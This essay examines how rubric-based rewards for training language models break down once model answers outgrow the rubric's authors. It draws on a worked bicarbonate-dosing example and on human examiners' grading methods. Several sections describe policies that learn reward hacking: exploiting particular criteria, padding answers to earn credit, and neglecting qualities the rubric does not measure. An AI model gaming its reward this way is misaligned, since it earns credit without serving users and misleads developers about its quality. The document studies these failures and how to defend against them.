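# Applying human methods for grading top performers to rubric rewards for superhuman AI

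## Rubric rewards and the grading of work at the top of the scale

A rubric reward is a numerical score for a language model's answer to an open-ended question. A second language model checks the answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Developers use these scores to train models on tasks like medical advice, which, unlike arithmetic, have no single correct solution that a program can check answers against. The people who write the rubric must know what a good answer contains. When the model being trained writes better answers than they could, the rubric may no longer separate its good answers from its best ones.

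Exam boards and sports federations faced a similar problem long before language models existed, because they rank performers who can do things that most of their examiners cannot. They developed a handful of practices for this, most of which have some counterpart in reward design.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Rubric rewards mostly use yes-or-no criteria.

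### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed turning rubrics, which researchers had mostly used to evaluate finished models, into a training signal. In the ideal case a specialist writes the criteria for one task. The policy, meaning the model in training, then samples several answers to that task (16 in their experiments). A judge, meaning the second language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer, and a weighted average of the marks becomes the reward:

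$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. The denominator sums only the positive weights, as in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). The equation in *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the sum of all weights, which would give a flawless answer a score slightly above 1 whenever the rubric contains a negative weight.

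In one of the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues, a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours, given blood values that include a "base deficit" (roughly, how much base his blood lacks) of 40 mEq/L. A textbook formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction has its own risks.

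Suppose the policy samples two answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq from the patient's values and advises giving all of it within four hours, with no warning. Answer B does the same calculation, calls the acidosis severe, explains why a partial correction is safer and recommends 150 mEq, but doesn't restate the patient's pH and blood gases.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
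|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | unmet | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | unmet | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 3 | unmet | met |
| Reads a base deficit of 40 as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | unmet | met |
| Works the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation | 3 | met | unmet |
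| Fault: full dose with no mention of the risks | −1 | met | unmet |
| **Reward** | | 7/22 = 0.32 | 19/22 = 0.86 |

Training then makes answers that score above the average for their task more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The ranking is right, though answer A loses only one point directly for its dangerous advice. Most of the gap comes from what answer A left out.

A language model wrote that rubric. Specialists' rubrics are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of theirs from reference answers. To test how the source of the rubric affects training, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and held out 1,000 questions for the test. In these runs the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of the weighted sum. The trained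 model scored 34.8% with physician-written rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics that drew on a reference answer, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics that did not. It scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. So a model can write the rubrics, at least at this scale, but it writes better criteria when someone has already supplied a good answer, and good answers are scarce at the top of the grading scale.

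### Three ways to fail on work better than the authors'

Suppose training succeeds, and every answer the policy samples now looks like answer B with the blood gases added. All of them score 22/22. One answer may also include a search for the cause of the acidosis and a repeat blood test, but it gets the same reward as an answer without them, so training doesn't favor either. This is saturation, in which nearly all of a policy's answers meet a criterion, so the criterion no longer distinguishes between them.

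Saturation is common. For *RuACT* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei trained Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* and recorded 122,768 observations, each of one criterion applied to a group of sampled answers. Every answer met the criterion in 35.69% of the observations, and none did in another 25.19%. In both cases the criterion adds the same amount to every answer in the group, so changing the weights cannot help. The researchers then had a separate judge score answers from the untrained model on a finer scale, and it found differences in quality in 71% of the saturated cases. The judge was also a language model, so this is weaker evidence than an expert verdict. Qwen3-4B is a small model and clearly less skilled than a senior physician, so saturation evidently sets in one criterion at a time, long before a policy surpasses the rubric's author overall.

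New rubrics do not automatically stop answers from earning the same reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to write answers and rubrics in alternating phases and tested it on 100 fixed prompts. The share of prompts on which all sampled answers earned the same reward stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Part of that rise may have come from the answers becoming more alike rather than from the rubrics failing to distinguish them, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

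A rubric can also fail by penalizing a better approach, as the one for the bicarbonate question does. Given the patient's pH of 7.05 and bicarbonate of 5 mEq/L, the standard equation for base deficit gives about 23, so the stated 40 cannot be right. A careful answer would point this out, calculate roughly 450 mEq instead of 780, and still begin with 150. A strict judge would mark two criteria unmet, the one that requires 780 and the one that treats the 40 as a fact about the patient. The careful answer would therefore score 17/22, or 0.77, while Answer B, which used the wrong number, scores 0.86. The reference answer also used the 40, and the rubric was based on it. A specialist's rubric can go wrong in the same way whenever the policy's answer corrects something the specialist missed.

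Tkachenko and colleagues have a test that can catch some of these criteria. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and delete any criterion that the weaker model's answers meet more often by over ten percentage points. The test relies on the stronger model's answers being better. This is very likely for GPT-6 and GPT-4, their example, but much less certain for two versions of the same policy a few hundred training steps apart.

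Rubrics also tend to reward more content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward avoiding something held 8.6%. An expert who leaves out a needless test or a redundant list of possible causes will often lose points for it.

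A sound criterion helps only if the judge can tell whether an answer meets it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", where the judge marks a criterion as met although the required information or action is missing. An answer to the bicarbonate question that only advises "careful dosing to avoid overcorrection" might get the four points for explaining partial correction. Better rubrics reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. In *RubricBench* (2026), which tests how well judges' decisions match human standards, accuracy peaked in the high 50s with model-written rubrics and levelled off at about 85% with human-written ones.

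How much this matters depends on the criteria. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) found that three model judges agreed with expert verdicts on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 narrow yes-or-no criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out any criterion too subjective or complex for a simple judge to grade reliably. This is sensible advice for keeping noise out of the reward, but the difference between two excellent answers is often subjective or complex. Leaving out such criteria therefore makes it harder to achieve the "headroom" they also want, meaning that a rubric stays sensitive to real differences among answers from future, stronger models.

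### Have policies reached the authors' level?

Medicine has the most evidence, because physicians write many of the rubrics and researchers keep testing physicians against models. By mid-2025, models were ahead on difficult diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft paper, tested models and physicians on simulated cases in which they asked questions and ordered tests step by step. OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy without any special setup. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for coordinating language models, reached 85.5%, about four times the accuracy of experienced physicians.

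The gap remained when physicians could use reference works. Microsoft published a fuller study in *Science* in October 2026, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone and the study included no specialist teams, so it doesn't show how the system compares with the best group of doctors a hospital could assemble.

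Diagnosis is also a narrower skill than writing a good reply to a patient, and most medical rubrics grade the reply. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) tests this broader skill more directly. Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities including accuracy, communication and completeness. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison is relevant to rubrics because physicians also provide the feedback that OpenAI turns into grading criteria.

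A specialist who does worse than a model when each works alone may still be able to improve the model's answers. In comments for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield highlighted an experiment on decisions about patients' treatment. Physicians scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suspects that the doctors deferred to the model. If so, they may have tried to add little, and the experiment is weak evidence of how much they could have added.

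Policies still have room to improve on some rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Physician-written answers scored 43.7, well short of the criteria other physicians had set. Listing what an ideal answer would contain is easier than writing one, so a rubric can still be used to grade answers somewhat better than its author could write. Ismail and colleagues found even more room for improvement on five deliberately hard clinical scenarios. Three leading models of early 2026 met between 37% and 47% of the criteria on average, and no model met 55 of the 108 most important ones. Five scenarios are very few, and the clinicians derived the criteria from their own reference answers, which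 favors their way of handling a case. Overall, it seems that policies have passed typical rubric authors on many ordinary medical questions but still fall far short of some expert rubrics.

### What examiners do about it

Human graders have several ways to tell the best work apart in the top band, the highest range of a scale. An examiner may add up the points and then adjust the total to reflect the quality of the work as a whole. In comparative judgment, examiners decide which of two pieces of work is better and repeat this with other pairs until a ranking emerges. Norm-referenced grading, or grading on a curve, awards marks by position in the group, so the best work stands out even when all of it is good. Gymnastics judges give a difficulty score with no maximum and score the execution separately. Chess players earn their ratings by beating other rated players, so no examiner has to understand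 their moves. Exam boards keep sample scripts that define what each grade means and replace them when they no longer represent the standard.

The comparison with human grading may fail in three ways. First, training pushes a policy toward whatever raises the reward, even if it is a mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies trained on a weighted sum of criteria improved on that kind of rubric but fell below the untrained model on physician-consensus criteria held back from training. Second, a single judge may issue millions of verdicts in one training run, so a quirk that would affect a few exam candidates can affect every answer the policy learns from. Third, an exam board can send a disputed script to a more senior examiner, but there may be no one more expert to review the answers of a policy that has surpassed the specialists.

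## Why errors among the best answers cost the most in training

Two rubrics can be equally accurate on average and still train very different policies, because scoring errors do more damage at some points of the scale than at others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors among the best answers do the most damage. Its theorem covers any reward that only approximates what the developer wants, and the paper applies it to rubrics.

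### How training weights answers by their scores

The theorem involves two scores for each answer. The true reward $r^*$ is the score a perfect judge would give, which nobody can observe. The proxy reward $r$ is the score the developer computes, for instance from a rubric. A function $f$ maps the true reward to the proxy reward, so $r = f(r^*)$. If $f(0.7) = 0.4$, every answer with a true reward of 0.7 gets a proxy reward of 0.4.

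Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, measured by the KL divergence. This is calculated by sampling answers from the trained policy, finding how many times more likely each one is than it was under $\pi_0$, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from $\pi_0$ to increase the reward.

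At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained policy therefore weights each answer exponentially by its proxy reward. If the starting model produces two answers equally often, and their proxy rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other at a penalty of 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often at a penalty of 0.01.

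### A worked example

To get exact numbers, Zhang and colleagues assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the starting model's answers. A true reward of 0.9 then means that an answer beats 90% of what the starting model writes, and the policy's average true reward is also its win rate against the starting model. They assume that proxy rewards are spread evenly too, so the proxy can put answers in the wrong order but cannot bunch them together. The win rate is then

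$$W=\int_0^1 p(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad p(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of the answers that the proxy scores at $u$, and $p(u)$ is how densely the trained policy's answers cluster at that score. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so two proxies with the same penalty move the policy equally far and differ only in where they take it. A penalty of 0.1 is roughly as selective as sampling 10 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and a penalty of 0.01 is like keeping the best of 100.

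The formula gives these win rates for four proxies:

| What the proxy gets wrong | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Ranks the worst 10% in reverse | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Ranks the top 10% in reverse | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Ranks only the top 10% correctly, the rest in reverse | 0.642 | 0.990 |

Reversing the order of the worst tenth of answers lowers the win rate by about 0.000001 at a penalty of 0.1 and by even less at 0.01. Reversing the top tenth lowers it by 0.01 and 0.08, respectively. The top tenth matters more because answers in the proxy's top tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy writes at the larger penalty and 99.995% at the smaller one. At the smaller penalty, the win rate therefore depends almost entirely on the order within that tenth.

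When the proxy reward reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, weakening the penalty raises the win rate to a peak of about 0.925, at a penalty near 0.037, and then lowers it toward 0.9. This is over-optimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Zhang and colleagues describe the win rate as collapsing, which is too strong for an error of this size. As the penalty approaches zero, the win rate approaches one minus the fraction of answers reversed, so a proxy that reversed the top half would end at 0.5, no better than the starting model.

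They conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a proxy that ranks the best answers correctly is enough to guide training well. The last row of the table supports the second conclusion at a penalty of 0.01 but not at 0.1, where over a third of the policy's answers still come from the part that the proxy ranks in reverse. If the proxy instead ranks the top 40% correctly and reverses the rest, the win rate at 0.1 recovers to 0.893. How far down from the top a rubric needs to rank answers correctly therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to train against it.

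In practice, rubrics seem to be weakest at comparing the best answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and compared the resulting scores with the same model's direct choice between two answers. The scores matched that choice in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The 40.3% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss, because the study counted ties as errors. Many of the misses may be pairs in which both answers met the same criteria. Refining the rubrics with pairs of strong answers raised the agreement rate and improved the trained policies.

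The theorem doesn't cover ties like these because it requires evenly spread proxy rewards, but a more general formula in the same paper does. If every answer in the top tenth gets the same score, the win rate at a penalty of 0.01 is about 0.95. The policy picks among the top answers at random, which lowers the win rate half as much as preferring the worst of them would. Saturation is therefore less harmful than penalizing the better approach.

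The even spread also leaves out how much the differences matter. It treats the step from the 98th to the 99th percentile as equal to the step from the 50th to the 51st, but in medicine one might be a clearer sentence and the other a missed diagnosis. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a loss of 0.08 in win rate is trivial or serious.

### When equally good answers get different scores

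The function $f$ gives equally good answers equal scores, but rubrics don't. One answer may happen to use the wording a criterion requires, or the judge may credit it for something it doesn't contain.

Suppose a judge scores 99 answers in 100 perfectly and gives full marks to the remaining one whatever its quality. This fault would barely lower the judge's measured accuracy. But with the same exponential weighting and a penalty of 0.1, these overrated answers grow from 1% of the starting model's output to 9% of the trained policy's, and the win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.86. At a penalty of 0.01, they grow to about half of the policy's output, and the win rate falls from 0.99 to 0.74. With no penalty, the policy would write only overrated answers. Their average quality is the same as the starting model's, so the win rate would fall to 0.5.

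Most of these errors concern mediocre or poor answers. Errors matter when they change which answers end up at the top of the proxy's scale, whatever the true quality of those answers. The proxy in the last row of the table succeeds because it ranks the top tenth correctly and keeps all other answers out of it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. If a flawed step gets a spuriously high reward, exponential weighting can make that step disproportionately likely.

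Whether training still improves quality despite this kind of error depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are sufficiently rare, weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model still raises true quality without limit. If very large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn an enormous proxy reward while hardly differing from the starting model and being no better than it. Such a policy occasionally writes an answer that is overrated by enough to raise its average reward.

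A rubric reward cannot exceed 1, which rules out that extreme case. But the reassuring half of the result doesn't apply either. It assumes that quality has no upper limit, so an excellent answer can always outscore an overrated one. On a rubric with a maximum, an overrated answer can tie with the best answer. The errors are also unlikely to be independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In the bicarbonate example, the careful answer lost points because it was better than the reference.

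### More than one kind of quality

The theorem also ranks all answers on a single scale from worst to best. But medical replies, for example, can vary separately in accuracy, clarity and completeness, and a rubric usually covers only some of these qualities. An answer can therefore score in the top tenth on the rubric and still be near the bottom on a quality the rubric omits.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this with a result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees paid for measurable tasks shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang treat a trained model as dividing a limited amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. They conclude that the model will put less effort into the omitted qualities than the developer would choose.

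Suppose the developer values two qualities equally, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. If the rubric covers only one quality, and the model's behavior follows the rubric and the developer's real wishes in equal measure, the split becomes 80–20 in favor of the covered quality, even if the rubric ranks answers perfectly on that quality.

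The argument treats a model as having an effort budget, which is a loose description of a neural network. It also shows only that the neglected quality falls short of the ideal, not that training makes it worse than before. Training can make it worse, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which judges with the rubric preferred a medical policy to its starting model, but judges without the rubric did not.

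### Training that stops before the optimum

The exponential formula describes the best possible policy for a given proxy and penalty. Training moves toward that policy in small steps and may stop early or get stuck.

Training may also lead toward a slightly different policy. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) found in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the policy GRPO settles on does not follow the exponential formula. An answer's weight still increases with its relative reward, so the top of the scale still counts most, but the exact win rates in the table would change.

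Training can also be slow even when the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the reward gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum ten times longer. A rubric that ranks the top answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores may therefore do little to improve the policy. The earlier theorem avoids this problem because its proxy rewards are evenly spread.

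In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified policy and found, in partial agreement with Zhang and colleagues, that errors usually do little harm during training if the answer still scores below the policy's initial average. Errors on answers that the starting model almost never writes also matter little. A rubric that misjudges brilliant but rare answers therefore does little harm at first, because a policy that samples 16 answers per prompt will seldom produce one. Those errors matter more if training makes such answers common.

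But errors in the middle of the scale can also matter a great deal. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, training can first make the mediocre answer more likely and then stall for an arbitrarily long time. Shang and colleagues proved that scoring such an answer too low can speed up progress, while giving a poor but common answer a middling score can slow it down. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the outset, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach both. In other cases with an easy and a hard constraint, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Rubric scores are almost entirely partial credit, so scoring the best answers accurately is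 of little use if the scores for middling answers keep the policy from learning to produce the best ones.

How far training should go also depends on how much information the proxy contains. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy models of up to 4 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, which stood in for the true reward. The gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By their formula, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The policy in the worked example moves further than that at a penalty of 0.01. They studied learned reward models, not rubrics, but a rubric's author also needs more comparisons between good answers to make finer distinctions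 at the top.

### Why exam boards can live with a blurred top band

Examiners also make many errors. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports estimates from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, of the probability that a single paper receives the "definitive" grade, which is based on senior examiners' marks. It was just over 62% in history and over 85% in physics. These figures cover all grades, not just the highest.

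A grading error in training affects later answers, because training shifts the model toward the answers that scored highest. If an answer is ranked first by mistake, the model then tends to write many more like it. An error in grading an exam can deny a candidate a university place, but it doesn't change the essays. If an examiner reverses the order of the ten best essays in a hundred, up to ten candidates get the wrong rank, but next year's candidates won't write thousands of essays like the one wrongly placed first.

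Exam marking can also shape later answers, because teachers study mark schemes and prepare their students for them. A lasting quirk in the marking can therefore spread from one cohort to the next. A one-off error in marking a single script does not spread this way, but in training, one overrated answer can be enough to make similar answers more common.

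## An overall judgment that can overrule the checklist

Examiners can rank the same clinical performances in opposite orders depending on whether they use a checklist or an overall rating. Many medical schools use the OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which candidates move through a series of stations and often meet an actor playing a patient. The examiner either ticks off a list of questions and actions or rates the performance as a whole. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, used both methods to score 14 clerks (students on clinical placements), 14 residents (doctors in postgraduate training) and 14 family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The physicians had the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

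The likely reason is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions. They can tell from a few early answers which diagnoses to take seriously, so they skip questions that would only rule out the rest. A checklist gives credit for each question asked, which favors a student who works through all of them. An examiner who rates the whole performance can see that the doctor didn't need the skipped questions.

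Wood and Pugh challenged the general claim in 2019, pointing out that it rested mainly on those two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists and rating scales at 27 stations, testing internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, scores on both instruments rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores.

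Both results may be right, because the most senior candidates in the 2019 study were still in training, while the top group in the 1999 study had finished it. Checklist scores can track progress while doctors are learning to do more of the recommended things, then stop reflecting skill once progress means knowing what to leave out. Neither study followed doctors across that change, so this is a guess. If it is correct, a rubric could work well for most of a training run, then start penalizing the policy at about the point where it surpasses the people who wrote the rubric.

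### Sadler's case against fixed criteria

The education researcher Royce Sadler thinks the problem goes deeper than badly chosen checklist items. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no fixed list of criteria, combined by a formula, can fully capture the quality of complex work such as an essay or a design. He bases this on six anomalies that he discussed with university teachers:

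1. Markers rarely go through the criteria one by one. They form an overall view as they read and fill in the criteria afterwards.
2. The overall view often disagrees with the total. A brilliant essay may not be outstanding on every criterion, and an essay that does well on each may be mediocre. Many markers then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they had in mind.
3. Sometimes the decisive quality is missing from the list. The marker cannot openly count it, because the students were told that only the listed criteria would matter.
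4. Criteria that looked distinct on paper blur into each other during marking.
5. Different teachers use different lists for the same kind of work.
6. Two markers may agree on the grade and disagree about the criteria.

An overall judgment can differ from a checklist score partly because any list is a small sample of the possible criteria. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists. Criteria also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a pair may matter more than either criterion does separately, which a sum ignores. A sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other.

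Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but poor overall. The physicians in the 1999 study are a counterexample of the first kind.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) points out that the faults of criteria do not show that overall judgments are better. It finds that claims for the validity of overall marking are largely unsubstantiated, partly because a single mark doesn't show which criteria each marker used. Sadler himself lists well-documented faults in overall marking. For instance, a middling essay gets a lower mark after a run of excellent ones, and a marker's opinion of the student can affect the grade.

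The 2019 paper also describes a marking rule, used in one UK university department, that lets examiners depart from the criteria. Markers record a level for each criterion but decide the percentage mark by considering all the criteria together. No formula connects the two, so an essay can get a better or worse mark than its criterion levels suggest. This gives markers more freedom than a right to correct a total would, because the levels are never added up.

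The researchers used machine learning on 3,436 exam answers to estimate how much each criterion had influenced the marks. The criteria with the largest estimated influence differed from those that staff expected to matter most. Letting markers depart from the criteria therefore made it harder for the department to know what it was rewarding.

### Raising a total and lowering it

A holistic override is a rule that lets an overall judgment change the criteria's total score. An upward override gives credit for excellence that the criteria don't mention. A downward override, or veto, removes credit because of a fault that nothing else can offset. British driving examiners apply a veto when they fail a candidate for one serious fault, however good the rest of the drive was.

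The people who write the rules can often list fatal faults in advance, because they know what kills patients or crashes cars. An override that raises a grade is meant for excellence they did not foresee, so it has to rely on whoever is judging at the time.

In the bicarbonate question from the first section, answer B accepted the impossible base deficit of 40, while the careful answer, here called answer C, corrected it. Both recommended the same safe dose. Suppose the policy also writes answer D, which meets every criterion but says to add calcium to the same infusion. Calcium and bicarbonate react to form solid particles, which should never enter a vein. The rubric lists adding calcium as a fault with a weight of −1.

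| Answer | Weighted sum | Sum with a veto for the calcium fault | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: accepts the wrong value, safe dose | 19/22 = 0.86 | 0.86 | 7 out of 10 |
| C: corrects the value, safe dose | 17/22 = 0.77 | 0.77 | 9 out of 10 |
| D: meets every criterion, adds calcium | 21/22 = 0.95 | 0 | 2 out of 10 |
| **Ranking** | D, B, C | B, C, D | C, B, D |

The overall scores are invented, but they are what a judge might give if it noticed both the impossible value and the calcium.

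Suppose training compares each answer with the average of the three. Under the weighted sum, that average is 19/22, so training makes the dangerous answer D more likely, makes the careful answer C less likely and leaves B alone. The veto removes the danger but still favors B over C. Only the overall score favors C, and only if the judge has enough knowledge to detect that the rubric is wrong. A judge that accepts the rubric's value of 40 would probably put B first, and one that also misses the calcium would put D first.

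### One overall score with the rubric in view

The simplest way to allow overrides in both directions is to let the judge read the rubric and then choose the score, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge sees all the criteria, each labeled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation, the weighted sum from the first section, requires the developer to turn the labels into numbers. Gunjal and colleagues chose 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

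Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. The paper describes fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but brittle, and leaves the choice between the two methods to the developer.

The rubric still mattered. Compared with a judge that gave a 1–10 rating without a rubric, implicit aggregation improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the HealthBench experiment described earlier, the model trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9%, while a model trained with a judge that saw a reference answer instead of a rubric scored 31.7%. Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges of several sizes on pairs of medical answers, each containing an approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. Every judge identified the better answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

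These results are weak evidence about whether an overall judgment rewards excellence that the checklist omits. HealthBench scores answers against physicians' fixed criteria, so a policy that learned to do something valuable beyond them would get no credit for it. The advantage over the weighted sum could come entirely from the judge weighing the listed criteria more sensibly.

### Vetoes

A veto changes the reward formula very little. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward $r(y)$ by the verdicts on a set $V$ of veto criteria:

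$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{j\in V}s_j(y)$$

Here $s_j(y)$ is 0 if answer $y$ violates veto criterion $j$ and 1 otherwise, so a single violation sets the whole reward to zero. *CARE* reserves vetoes for reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task better.

Other developers also veto answers that lack something essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The remaining criteria affect the reward only if the answer passes this check.

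Veto criteria can be based on the exploits a policy finds during training, as in an earlier system by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), described in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. In early training runs, their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types and wrote a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric" against them. Later training stages used this rubric as a constraint, and in their framework a failure on such a rubric can cancel the reward from every other criterion. They report that this prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer training.

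Their finished model, trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 65.3 to 70.5 on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following. But the whole system included over 10,000 rubrics and several other changes to the reward, so we can't tell from this result how much the veto contributed.

The same system stretches the upper end of the scale, so small differences between high-scoring answers become larger differences in reward. This should help when a rubric gives the best answers nearly equal scores, but not when it gives them the same score, because equal scores stay equal after stretching.

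Vetoes also make grading errors more harmful. Suppose a rubric has five veto criteria, and the judge wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, a flawless answer loses its entire reward 23% of the time. A mistaken criterion does even more harm, because it penalizes a good answer every time. If the bicarbonate rubric treated "reads a base deficit of 40 as severe acidosis" as essential, the careful answer's reward would always fall from 0.77 to zero. Vetoes are therefore best suited to faults that a better answer would never contain, such as adding calcium to the infusion. They are a poor fit for departures from the reference calculation, which a better answer might make.

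### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, applies a veto to small groups of criteria. It is based on the premise that a weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision by meeting easy extra criteria. A policy trained on a weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters in response to the prompt "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

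The researchers also measured this incentive before training, by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Removing the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase could change it.

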